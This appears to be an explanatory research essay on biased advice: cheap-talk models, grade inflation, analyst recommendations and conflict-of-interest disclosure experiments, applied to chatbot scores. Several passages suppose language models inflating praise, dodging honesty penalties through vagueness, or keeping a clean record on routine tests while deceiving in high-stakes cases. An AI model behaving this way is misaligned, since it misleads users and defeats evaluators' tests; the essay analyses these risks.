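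Partial scepticism doesn't help literal users much. If they subtract a fixed amount from every report, the adviser exaggerates by that much more, and they end up with the same estimates as before.

The adviser gets exactly the average response it wants, no matter how few users are literal. This reverses an implication of the Crawford and Sobel model, in which the adviser's bias hurts the adviser as well as the people it advises. In that model, a financial firm would choose to separate its research from its investment banking, because investors would otherwise discount the research. Kartik and colleagues point out that a firm with some literal clients may profit from combining the two, which gives regulators a reason to require their separation.

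The formula is the same if the adviser faces a single user who is literal with probability *a*, but the adviser is then worse off. An informed user chooses lower than the adviser prefers and a literal user chooses higher, so the adviser never gets its preferred choice unless the user is certain to be literal. Its average loss is *b*²(1/*a* − 1), or 0.13 for a bias of 0.12 and a one in ten chance that the user is literal. This happens even if the user is not literal, as long as the adviser thinks they might be.

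A disincentive to lie has a similar effect even if every user is informed. Suppose exaggerating lowers the adviser's payoff by *k* times the square of the exaggeration, perhaps because of possible penalties or a dislike of lying. Exaggerating slightly more would raise the user's choice, which is worth more to an adviser with a larger *b*. It would also increase the loss from lying, and by more the further the report already is from the truth. On a scale that starts at 0, these two effects balance at an exaggeration that is zero at the lowest state and approaches *b*/*k* as the state rises. The adviser accepts this loss even though its exaggeration fools nobody, because users expect inflated reports and would take an honest one as a sign of a lower state.

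### What happens at the top of the scale

These rules work only if the adviser can make claims above the highest state. Kartik (2008) models lying costs with states and claims limited to a scale from 0 to 1, and proves that full disclosure is then impossible, however high the costs are. The adviser has to claim more than the truth to stop users from mistaking a state for a lower one, but at the top of the scale there is no higher claim to make.

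In the equilibria that Kartik describes, the adviser gives each low state its own inflated report and reports the maximum for all high states. With a bias of 0.12 and *k* equal to 1, Kartik's equations put the line between low and high states at about 0.83. The adviser adds close to 0.12 for most states below the line and reports 1 for every state above it. The informed user's average loss is only 0.0004, because the group of high states is small. If lying costs a quarter as much, the line drops to 0.56 and the loss rises to 0.007. That is still much lower than the 0.035 under cheap talk, and lower than the loss from letting the adviser decide. As the cost of lying falls towards zero, the adviser makes the maximum claim for nearly every state, and only costless differences in wording can separate them.

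Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, did the same exercise with literal users and found the same shape. The adviser adds *b*/*a* up to some state and reports the maximum, or very nearly the maximum, above it. With a bias of 0.12, their formulas give:

| Share of literal users | Adviser adds | States that get the maximum | Literal user's loss | Informed user's loss | Average loss |
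|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12 | above 0.88 | 0.013 | – | 0.013 |
| 50% | 0.24 | above 0.71 | 0.049 | 0.002 | 0.025 |
| 30% | 0.40 | above 0.58 | 0.118 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| 0% | cheap talk, two ranges | – | – | 0.035 | 0.035 |

If half the users are literal, plans worth 0.20 and 0.35 get reports of 0.44 and 0.59, and an informed user can work out each plan's true value. Plans worth 0.80 and 0.95 both get a report of 1. An informed user can therefore rule out bad plans as well as they could with accurate reports, but can't use the reports to choose among the best plans.

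The table also shows why Ottaviani and Squintani are wary of consumer education. If education cuts the share of literal users from 50% to 30%, the loss falls from 0.049 to 0.006 for those who learn to decode the advice. But it more than doubles for those who remain literal and triples for those who were already informed. Users are better off if all are literal than if all are informed. Reducing the adviser's bias has no such side effect, because the adviser then reveals a wider range of states.

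Other equilibria are possible. Ottaviani and Squintani show that the ranges of the cheap-talk model can also occur when few users are literal, but only if informed users interpret unexpected reports in rather implausible ways. Full disclosure would be possible again if literal users believed reports above the maximum, such as 11 out of 10.

### Grades at Harvard

University grades have a fixed maximum, and teachers have reasons to be generous. Kartik and colleagues mention teachers who inflate grades to help their students get better jobs than they deserve. Harvard College's guidelines reserve an A for work of "exceptional quality", but in October 2025 Harvard's Office of Undergraduate Education reported that A's made up 24% of all grades at the college in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025.

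Suppose that instructors still rank students' work correctly, that the work itself hasn't changed, and that only the cutoff for an A has moved. The chance that an A marks work in the top tenth would then have fallen from 42% to 17%, but a grade below A would have become a better sign of weak work. The grades need not carry less information overall. Taken alone, the split between A and everything else carries 0.80 bits when 24% of grades are A's and 0.97 bits when 60% are, because a more even split carries more information on average.

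Harvard's prize for the graduating student with the highest average used to go to one student, or occasionally two, but 55 students tied for it in 2025, according to KFGO's *When an "A" used to mean something*. The James G. Martin Center puts that year's cutoff for the highest class of honours at 3.989, on a scale where straight A's give 4.

Appeals to instructors had some effect. The share of A's fell to 53.4% in the semester when the report came out (Bilger, 2026, *Harvard gives fewer As after report exposed massive grade inflation*). In May 2026 the faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's to 20% of the students in a course plus four (Harvard FAS, *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*), so a class of 100 may have 24 A's and a class of ten may have six. The cap takes effect in the autumn of 2027, but the dean has urged instructors to follow it before then (The Harvard Crimson, 2026,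 *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'*).

Under a cap, an A for one student can mean no A for another, so generous grading can now hurt other students. But the cap does not cover A-minuses, so grades could bunch there instead. In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, a Harvard instructor's account of adapting a course to the new rule, Rinard (2026) aims to give at least an A-minus to everyone who does truly excellent work. Harvard will also replace the grade point average with an average percentile rank. Ranking removes any constant exaggeration within a course, but it cannot separate students who received the same top grade.

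### What the models assume about the adviser

In all these models, the adviser wants the user to go too high by some limited amount, and both sides roughly understand the situation. Other advisers want a "yes" whatever the state, like one that praises every business plan. Wolitzky notes that if the user has only one yes-or-no decision to make, no equilibrium with such an adviser conveys any information, because the adviser would always send whichever message made a "yes" more likely.

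An adviser whose praise can't be trusted may still give trustworthy comparisons, provided it has no favourite among the options. In an example that Wolitzky takes from the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller has two goods, a buyer wants at most one, and the seller doesn't care which one sells. The seller can then truthfully say which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Training a language model on users' approval might give it a motive like the seller's, a limited bias, or neither, and we can't tell which from the theory.

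The assumption that the adviser keeps adjusting to the user is more doubtful for a trained model. Constant exaggeration cannot last under cheap talk because the adviser exaggerates more once users start to discount. But a language model's weights stay fixed until the developer retrains it, even if a user starts subtracting 0.12. A model could therefore exaggerate by a constant amount for as long as it is in use, even though no equilibrium allows this, and language models placed in this game often do add a constant. Retraining on the reactions of users who had learned to discount might make each version exaggerate more than the last, with no guarantee that training would settle at an equilibrium.

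Fixed weights also affect whether the adviser can commit to a reporting policy. Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat language models as cheap-talk advisers because a model usually answers after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders have verified. But training sets the model's reporting rule before it sees any case, and outsiders can measure that rule by testing the model on cases with known answers. If users trusted such tests, the developer would be close to an adviser that can commit. With squared losses, that adviser would disclose everything it knows, since its own loss is the user's loss plus a constant.

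Training that penalises false statements is roughly like imposing a lying cost, but the assumption about how users interpret silence is doubtful for chatbots. Kartik extends the model to let the adviser withhold its figure at no cost, and finds equilibria in which it never does, because users take silence as a sign of the lowest possible state. Many people would instead read a chatbot's vague answer as caution. A chatbot that loses reward for false claims but not for vague ones could then avoid the penalty by being vague about bad plans, and those users would not rate the plans lower.

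## What must a user know to undo a bias, and how can it be learned?

In the last section's models, users who correct for an adviser's bias know exactly how large it is, but real users seldom do. Someone who asks a chatbot to score a business plan may suspect that the score is about two points too high, but it could be one point too high or four.

To see what this uncertainty costs, suppose plans vary in quality around a known average, with variance *S*. The adviser's report is the quality plus a bias, *r* = *s* + *b*. The user knows only that the bias of such advisers averages *m*, with variance *T*, and is unrelated to the quality of the plan. If quality is measured from its average, so that an average plan has *s* = 0, the user can subtract the expected bias and multiply the result by some weight *w*. The mean squared error is then

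(1 − *w*)²*S* + *w*²*T*.

The first term is the cost of responding too little to real differences between plans, and the second is the cost of responding to differences in bias. The total is smallest when (1 − *w*)*S* = *wT*, so the best weight is *S*/(*S* + *T*). This gives

best estimate = (*r* − *m*) · *S*/(*S* + *T*), remaining loss = *ST*/(*S* + *T*).

If quality and bias both follow normal distributions, no other rule does better. For other distributions, this is the best linear rule.

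Suppose the average plan is worth 5, *S* is 4, the expected bias is 2 and a plan gets a 9. Subtracting the expected bias gives 7, which is two points above average. If *T* is 1, the user should add 80% of that difference to the average and estimate 6.6. If *T* is 4, they should add half of it and estimate 6.

| Uncertainty about the bias (*T*) | Weight on the corrected report | Loss | Loss if the user only subtracts the expected bias |
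|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 16 |

A user who ignored the adviser and assumed every plan was average would have a loss of 4. So a user who only subtracts the expected bias does no better than one with no adviser when *T* is 4, and has four times the loss when *T* is 16.

In a single report, an uncertain bias does as much harm as random noise with the same variance. Asking again and averaging the answers reduces the noise but not a fixed bias.

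The calculation also assumes that bias and quality are unrelated. If an adviser tends to exaggerate more about good plans, a high report is better evidence of quality. With *T* at 1, a correlation of one half between bias and quality cuts the loss from 0.8 to 0.43, while a correlation of minus one half raises it to 1. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) similarly notes that people who game an algorithm can improve its predictions if the ease of manipulating is correlated with the outcome it predicts.

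### Company accounts

In 2000 the accounting researchers Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia built this kind of uncertainty into a model of company reports. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 6* and Nguyen's *Reporting Bias* (2015), both sets of Stanford slides, work through the model. A manager sees the firm's earnings and can add a bias *b* to the published figure, at a personal cost of *cb*²/2. The manager gains *x* for each unit the share price rises, and only the manager knows *x*. If the price rises by *β* for each unit of reported earnings, the manager's best choice is *b* = *βx*/*c*.

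If investors knew *x*, they could subtract the bias exactly, though the manager would still exaggerate, as in the lying-cost model of the last section. When they don't know *x*, they can subtract only the average bias, so they "get it right on average, but not all the time", as Smith puts it.

In the simplest case, where earnings measure the firm's value perfectly, the price response *β* is again *S*/(*S* + *T*). But *T* is now *β*² times the variance of *x*, divided by *c*², so it depends on how strongly investors respond. Suppose *S* is 4 and *c* is 1. If the standard deviation of *x* is 1.25, *β* is 0.8 and the loss is 0.8. If the standard deviation is 4, *β* is 0.5 and the loss is 2. In the second case, *T* is 4, but it would have been 16 if the price had moved one for one with reported earnings. When investors respond less strongly, exaggeration is less rewarding, so the differences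 in bias that they can't correct for are smaller.

Managers may prefer investors to be unsure of their motives. When investors know the motive, manipulation only hurts the manager. But when motives vary enough, a manager who doesn't yet know their own *x* would rather have the option to manipulate, since they will push the price up most when a high price is worth most to them. Smith also describes a variant by Ronald Dye and Sri Sridhar, in which investors are unsure about the cost of misreporting. In that variant, the spread of biases no longer depends on how the market responds, as in the simple model with a fixed *T*.

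*Uncertainty about managers' reporting objectives and investors' response to earnings reports* (Ferri, Zheng and Zou, 2018) tested the main prediction. In 2006 new rules required American companies to disclose more about executive pay, which gave investors some information about *x*. Companies adopted the rules at different times, so the researchers could compare those already covered with those not yet covered. Share prices responded more to earnings reports once companies were covered, mainly at profitable ones, and the change was larger among those the rules affected most.

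*To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, a study of cheap talk with uncertain biases, concludes that disclosing the bias never benefits either side. An example in the last section's cheap-talk model shows how secrecy can help. The state is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the adviser's bias is equally likely to be +0.25 or −0.25. If the user knows which it is, the adviser conveys nothing and the user's loss is 0.083. If the user doesn't know, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser says "high" or "low", and the user picks 0.69 after "high" and 0.31 after "low". The upward-biased adviser says "high" for states above 0.25, and the downward-biased one for states above 0.75. The user's loss falls to 0.048, and the adviser's falls from 0.146 to 0.064.

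Disclosure helps in one model and not in the other because Fischer and Verrecchia's managers pay for exaggerating, while cheap talk is free.

### Analysts who may be honest

In other cases the user doesn't know whether the adviser is biased at all. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) models investors who don't know whether an analyst shares their interests. Any doubt about this, however small, makes full disclosure impossible. If investors took every report as exact, an analyst who wanted a higher share price would imitate an honest analyst with slightly better news. The model also has equilibria in which analysts sort shares into a few categories, much as brokers do with "buy", "hold" and "sell".

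Morgan and Stocken found that, under certain conditions, honest analysts can credibly convey bad news but never good news. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a share is equally likely to be good or bad. Honest analysts say "buy" if it is good and "sell" if it is bad, while biased analysts always say "buy". If one analyst in five is biased, a "buy" raises an investor's confidence that the share is good from 50% to 83%. If half are biased, confidence rises only to 67%. In both cases a "sell" lowers it to zero, because only an honest analyst would say it.

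Blanes i Vidal (2003) derived the same asymmetry in a related model and tested it on a large database of earnings forecasts. The evidence supported the model's two predictions, that investors react more to bad news than to good and that the gap widens when they have more reason to suspect bias. Likewise, a user who suspects a chatbot of flattery has reason to give its criticism more weight than its praise, as long as the suspected bias runs only towards praise.

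### When people game a measure

The people being measured can also introduce bias. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) considers people who differ in their *natural action*, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can improve on that action for show. An observer sees only the combined result. As the stakes rise, the result reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Adding observers can therefore make the result less informative to existing ones. For example, if more lenders use a credit score, borrowers have more reason to manipulate it, and it may become less informative to the lenders who used it first.

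If everyone had the same known gaming ability, observers could subtract its effect. Variation in that ability causes the information loss, as variation in managers' motives did.

A decision-maker with enough influence can reduce this loss by committing to rely less on the measure. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) shows this for rules that plot as a straight line. For example, a search engine might rank websites by a score that equals a site's true relevance plus whatever its owners add by gaming. Owners add more when the ranking depends more on the score. With the same numbers as in the second company example (*S* of 4 and a standard deviation of 4), a search engine that keeps updating to the best estimated weight on the score can settle at 0.5, with a loss of 2. If it commits to a weight of 0.42, owners game less and the loss falls to 1.84.

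The promise is hard to keep because, at a weight of 0.42, the scores contain so much less gaming that the best weight, taking owners' behaviour as given, would be 0.59. Anyone free to reconsider would raise the weight, and the gaming would return. A single chatbot user, unlike a search engine, doesn't face this problem, because one person's scepticism doesn't change how the developer trains the model. For that user, *S*/(*S* + *T*) remains the best weight.

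### Learning the bias from outcomes

A user who gets to see how plans turn out can reduce *T*. Suppose each outcome equals the plan's true quality plus luck, with variance *V*. The report minus the outcome then equals the bias minus the luck, so each checked outcome gives one noisy measurement of the bias. If the bias is fixed and the luck is independent from plan to plan, the uncertainty remaining after *n* outcomes is

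*T*ₙ = 1/(1/*T* + *n*/*V*).

Each outcome adds 1/*V* to the precision, which is the reciprocal of the variance. The user's new estimate of the bias is an average of the original expectation and the observed gaps, each weighted by its precision.

Suppose the user initially expects a bias of 2, and *T* and *V* are both 4. Reports on the first three plans are 5, 1 and 6 points higher than the outcomes, an average of 4. The original expectation counts as much as one outcome, so the new estimate of the bias is (2 + 5 + 1 + 6)/4 = 3.5, and the remaining uncertainty is 1. If the next plan gets a 9, the user subtracts 3.5 to get 5.5. That is half a point above the average of 5, and the user should believe 80% of that half point, which gives an estimate of 5.4. Before seeing any outcomes, they would have estimated 6 from the same 9.

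| Outcomes checked | Uncertainty about the bias | Loss on the next plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 39 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The first few outcomes bring most of the benefit. How many a user needs depends on how much luck affects the outcomes. If *V* were 40, a user would need thirty outcomes to learn as much as they learn from three here.

Testing an adviser can reveal its bias sooner than waiting for outcomes. If a user asks for a score on an old plan whose quality they know exactly, *V* is 0 and a single score reveals a constant bias, provided the adviser doesn't also know the plan's quality. Tests can also show how people would game an algorithm. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* describes hiring participants to undermine parts of an algorithm and measuring how their efforts respond to incentives.

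### When experience doesn't help

Much advice never gets checked. Someone who drops a plan because an adviser disliked it won't find out how the plan would have done, and someone choosing a career sees the outcome of only the one they chose. While *n* is 0, asking more questions doesn't change the formula's result.

The bias may also vary from plan to plan. If it does so with variance 1, the user can learn its average from outcomes but not its value for the next plan. However many outcomes the user sees, the uncertainty can't fall below 1, nor the loss below 0.8. When the bias varies by topic, keeping a separate tally for each topic helps, but leaves fewer outcomes for estimating each bias. Thirty-nine outcomes divided evenly among thirteen topics with unrelated biases give three per topic, which leaves an uncertainty of 1 about each bias instead of the 0.1 that all thirty-nine would leave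 about a single bias.

Even slow changes in a bias limit how precisely a user can learn it. Suppose the bias shifts at random between one outcome and the next, with a variance of 0.2. The user's uncertainty about the bias in the next report then settles at 1, because each outcome reduces it by 0.2 and each shift adds 0.2 back. A new version of a model can undo the learning all at once. If its bias is unrelated to the old one's, a user who had reduced the uncertainty to 0.1 is back at 4.

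Users could learn an adviser's bias faster by pooling their outcomes, as long as the bias is the same for all of them. Pooling helps much less when the bias depends on who is asking, such as when the advice follows the user's own opinion.

Even a long record of accurate advice may not reveal an adviser's bias if the adviser's motives are hidden. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses the problem of deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. An adviser builds credibility by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations can then gain by using that credibility to deceive. An adviser who could gain either £1 by lying today or £20 by lying later can expect to gain more by waiting if the later opportunity has more than a 5% chance of arising.

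Suppose a user thinks an adviser is 90% likely to be honest and 10% likely to be waiting for a high-stakes chance to lie. Both kinds would answer a hundred routine questions correctly, so after a hundred correct answers the user should still be 90% confident that the adviser is honest. If dishonest advisers instead lied on half of all questions, just ten correct answers would raise that confidence to 99.99%. A good record is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest adviser would be unlikely to have one. Testing an AI system on routine questions has the same limitation if the system can distinguish them from high-stakes ones.

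The wish to stay credible can restrain advisers in the meantime. In a joint-venture experiment by Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), *Fool Me Once*, a leader knew more than the followers about the likely returns and often had more to gain from their investing. To protect their credibility, leaders sometimes didn't recommend an investment they could have profited from.

### What a user can learn without knowing the bias

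Some questions don't require the user to know the bias at all. If an adviser adds the same *b* to every score, then

*r*₁ − *r*₂ = (*s*₁ + *b*) − (*s*₂ + *b*) = *s*₁ − *s*₂.

The two scores therefore give the right ranking of the plans and the exact gap between them, even when *T* is so large that a single score is nearly useless. A user can compare scores to find the best of five plans, or to see whether a revision improved a draft by one point or three.

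The user still needs to know the bias *b* to choose between the best of the five plans and keeping the money in the bank, unless the adviser can also score the bank account and the same *b* applies to that score.

Differences are less robust than rankings. If the adviser stretches the scale, say by doubling every score, the ranking stays the same but the gaps double. If the bias varies independently from plan to plan with variance *W*, it adds 2*W* to the variance of each difference, and close rankings become unreliable. Scores from two advisers with different biases aren't comparable in this way, and neither are an old model's score for one draft and its successor's score for the next.

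### Inflated scores or better plans?

A user can detect a bias from high scores alone only if they know how high the scores should be. Suppose a user expects plans to average 5 and the adviser to add 2, but the scores average 9 instead of 7 over several thousand plans. A user who is certain about the plans should conclude that the bias is 4, while one who is certain about the bias should conclude that the plans average 7. A user who is equally unsure of both should divide the unexpected 2 points equally between them, putting the bias at 3 and the average plan at 6.

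No statistical method can determine the bias from scores alone, however many the user collects. Plans averaging 5 with a bias of 4 produce exactly the same pattern of scores as plans averaging 7 with a bias of 2. If the user's uncertainty about the plans' average quality and about the bias each starts with a variance of 4, more scores can reduce each variance to 2 but no lower. The rise in A's at Harvard poses the same problem, because either easier grading or better work could produce it.

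Outcomes let the user separate the adviser's bias from the quality of the plans, because the bias affects the scores but not how the plans turn out. A reliable prior belief about the plans also makes this possible. If the user knows that plans average 5, each score is a noisy measurement of the bias, and the uncertainty about the bias after *n* scores is 1/(1/*T* + *n*/*S*), even with no outcomes. With the numbers used above, a score is then as informative about the bias as a checked outcome. But if plans have improved by two points and the user still trusts the prior, they will attribute the whole improvement to the adviser's bias and underrate every later plan by about two points.

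### Knowing the rule but not being able to reverse it

A user may know the reporting rule exactly and still be unable to use it. Suppose an adviser multiplies each score from 1 to 10 by 3 and reports the remainder after dividing by 11. A plan worth 4 gets a 1, because 12 leaves a remainder of 1, and a plan worth 7 gets a 10. The rule is one-to-one, so the reports carry the full 3.32 bits. A user who knows to multiply the report by 4 and take the remainder after dividing by 11 can recover the score. But a user who can only fit a straight line from report to score reduces the mean squared error from 8.25 to 7.92.

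Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to what a particular user can do with it. The definition starts from the set of prediction rules available to the user. Let *L* be the lowest average value of −log₂ *p*(*s*) that any rule in the set achieves, where *p*(*s*) is the probability that the rule gives to the true state. Then

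usable information = *L* without the report − *L* with the report.

If the set contains every possible rule, this quantity equals Shannon's mutual information. If the set contains only straight-line predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, the quantity is proportional to the variance that the best line explains. For the remainder rule, the best line explains 4% of the total variance.

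Their main example is encryption. With unlimited computing power, someone could work out the original text from the encrypted one, so both carry the same Shannon information about anything a reader might want to predict. But for any reader with realistic computing power, the usable information in the encrypted text is close to zero. Modern cryptography relies on the assumption that some functions are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) draws the same distinction for the internal representations of neural networks, which can hold a lot of information in a form too convoluted for the next model to use.

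Processing can therefore increase usable information, although the data-processing inequality rules out any increase in Shannon's measure. For example, decrypting a message increases usable information, and so does using a second AI model to turn an adviser's convoluted answer into a plain number. The definition assumes that users have found the best rule in their set and can ignore a report that doesn't help, so usable information is never negative on average. It can be negative in a single case, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, when a model would have predicted better without the input.

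Complicated rules also take longer to learn. A user can work out a constant shift from one exact outcome. A user who knows only that the adviser has shuffled the ten scores may have to see nine of them matched with their true values before being certain of the tenth. No practical number of examples would be enough to decode a well-encrypted message.

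## Do people discount biased advice by the right amount?

A user who knows an adviser's motives, or has seen how its earlier advice turned out, can in principle correct for its bias. Whether people do so varies widely between settings. In one laboratory game, players discounted inflated promises by about the right amount. Small investors took inflated stock recommendations at face value, and people warned about an adviser's conflict of interest corrected for only about half of the exaggeration.

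### Promises that everyone reads down

*Communication in context* (Casella, Kartik and colleagues, 2018) studied promises about money. A sender promises to give a receiver a whole number of dollars out of $10, and the receiver decides whether to play. If the receiver declines, both get $2. If the receiver plays, the sender divides the $10 and is free to ignore the promise. In a second version, two senders make competing promises, the receiver picks one sender, and the other gets $2.

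In the laboratory, 189 students played eight rounds with changing partners. Another 994 people played a single round online for a tenth of the money. Competition raised the average promise in every set of data (online amounts scaled up to $10):

| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, first round | $4.80 | $5.60 |
| Laboratory, all rounds | $4.90 | $5.90 |
| Online | $4.75 | $5.15 |

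Competition did not significantly change how much senders gave, how much receivers expected or how often receivers agreed to play. Receivers therefore neither took the bigger promises literally nor became more suspicious.

The meaning of a $6 promise changed most. With one sender, few people promised $6, and more than half of those promises led to no money. With two senders, fewer than one in five $6 promises led to no money, and a promise of $6 brought about as much on average as a promise of $5. Laboratory receivers who were promised $6 most often expected $5, and senders most often thought that receivers expected $5. Casella and colleagues call this "6 is the new 5". Online players took promises more literally, and 44% of receivers expected the full $6 when a competing sender promised it.

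With two senders, promises of 5 and 6 brought roughly the same amount, while a promise of 7 brought less than either. Receivers had to know which promises were normal and which were too good to be true, so subtracting a dollar from every promise would have been the wrong correction.

Casella and colleagues explain the change with a model in which some senders always keep their word and the rest always give nothing. An honest sender with no rival has no reason to promise more than 5 if 5 is sure to be accepted, so a promise of 6 looks suspicious. If there is a rival, a promise of 5 can lose to a promise of 6, so honest senders may promise 6 too.

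Players never learned what their partners had given, so they must have known the new meaning beforehand or worked it out from the rules. The experiment can't show whether this understanding would last after repeated disappointment, or with stakes larger than a share of $10. There is also little evidence about promises of $6, because only four senders made one in the first laboratory round without competition. And senders control whether they keep their promises, whereas an adviser who scores a business plan can't make the score come true.

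### Investors and stock recommendations

Stock analysts rate shares on a five-step scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell". They have reasons to be generous, especially if their bank also earns fees from selling the company's new shares. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, found that fewer than 5% of about 121,000 American recommendations were "sell" or "strong sell". Affiliated analysts, whose banks had such ties, were about a quarter of a step more positive on average.

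To see who allowed for this, the researchers compared trades on the New York Stock Exchange of under $20,000, mostly by individuals, with trades of over $50,000, mostly by institutions. They measured whether buyers or sellers were unusually eager to trade in the two days from each recommendation. For unaffiliated analysts, the pattern was:

| Recommendation | Large investors | Small investors |
|---|---|---|
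| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large investors thus treated each recommendation as if it were one step lower, while small investors took it literally. Large investors also discounted positive recommendations further when the analyst was affiliated, but small investors did not. The journal version, *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007), also concludes that large traders adjust their response downward.

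Over a year, a portfolio that followed affiliated analysts' advice literally did 17.8% worse than expected given the market's performance, and one that followed unaffiliated analysts did 4.5% worse. An investor who bought only on "strong buy" and sold on everything else would have cut these shortfalls to 3.9% and 2.5%. Users could therefore have corrected for much of the distortion with a simple rule.

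Small investors didn't treat "hold" as bad news, although they could see that analysts almost never said "sell". They may not have known which analysts were affiliated, since finding out takes effort, but they didn't need to know this to notice how rare "sell" was. Large investors have other sources of information, so they may have reacted less to "buy" because they already knew the good news. This is a better objection, but it doesn't easily explain why they sold after "hold". *Analyze this* (2006), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes another study, which tracked reactions to more than 50,000 analysts' reports from 1993 to 1999 and also found that larger traders made more money from the advice.

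### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest

Regulators often require advisers to disclose their conflicts of interest so that users can allow for them. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosure can leave users worse off. Cain's dissertation of the same title details their experiment and a follow-up.

In the first experiment, 147 students played advisers or users, and the users estimated the value of six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Users saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for more accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when users were accurate, while the others earned more when users guessed too high. In half of the groups with the second incentive, users saw a note disclosing it in large bold type under the suggestion. Advisers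 also earned a bonus for an accurate private estimate, so comparing that estimate with their advice shows how far the advice departed from what they believed.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| User's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
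| Size of user's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| User's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration, from $3.32 to $7.10 above the adviser's own estimate. Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers who expect users to discount the advice may exaggerate more to make up for it, as in the cheap-talk model. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call *moral licensing*.

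It is hard to tell from the coin-jar estimates whether users discounted too little, because advisers without a conflict undervalued the jars, so exaggeration sometimes brought the advice closer to the truth. When advisers' conflicts were disclosed, users' estimates averaged $18.14, almost exactly the true average of $18.16, although their individual errors were larger than without disclosure.

The follow-up avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers, but not users, saw the prices and tax valuations of comparable homes. Each user kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers with a conflict to disclose had to write it out by hand. The average suggestion was $236,138 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when it was disclosed. Users discounted the advice more after disclosure, but their average estimate still rose from $221,209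 to $229,605, further above the average sale price of $190,384. That rise was not statistically significant, but users' earnings fell significantly, from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

Comparing each group with users whose advisers had no conflict shows how much of the exaggeration got through:

| | Increase in advice | Increase in estimates | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, hidden conflict | $3.68 | $2.60 | 71% |
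| Coins, disclosed conflict | $7.68 | $3.93 | 51% |
| Houses, hidden conflict | $31,807 | $18,680 | 59% |
| Houses, disclosed conflict | $50,754 | $25,770 | 51% |

Disclosure therefore did make users more sceptical. They were worse off because the advice deteriorated by more than their scepticism improved.

Subtracting the average exaggeration would not have solved the problem in the house experiment either, because advisers exaggerated by such different amounts. With disclosure, the standard deviation of their exaggeration was about $53,000, compared with about $10,500 for the house prices. By the last section's formula, a user who knew the typical price should have given the advice a weight of about 4%. The right weight for the actual users would have been higher because they didn't know the typical price, though they had a description of each house.

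### Later evidence on disclosure

Later studies have repeated the basic result and looked for its limits. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined how the two proposed mechanisms, strategic exaggeration and moral licensing, can each make advice more biased. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used jars of coins again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers must compete for clients.

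Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas a patient whose doctor discloses payments from a drug company can't tell whether they affected the prescription. This is a fair point about medicine, but it also means that disclosure doesn't always do harm. Users who can tell from a disclosure how much to discount should benefit from it, as Cain's dissertation accepts.

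The field evidence reviewed by Deck and Tracy is mixed too. A disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. The 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments from drug companies to prescribers, but fewer doctors received larger payments. These studies measure what doctors and companies did, so they don't show whether patients discounted the advice correctly.

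### More honesty and more trust than theory predicts

In laboratory versions of Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game, both players know the adviser's bias exactly, which makes these games a cleaner test of discounting. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, used five equally likely states, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The user picked a whole number from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the state, while the adviser earned most if the user's number exceeded the state by the amount of the bias.

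As the theory predicts, advisers revealed less and users relied on them less when the bias was larger. But both did more than the theory allows. With a bias of 4, the adviser's messages should carry no information and the user should always pick 5. In fact, when advisers said "5", the states were:

| True state | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 43.75% | 16.25% | 28.75% | 6.25% | 5% |

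These figures imply that the message reduces the user's uncertainty from 2.32 bits to 1.93, and that a user who heard "5" would earn about 80 points on average by picking 3, compared with 70 by picking 5. So a user who paid some attention to the message was not gullible.

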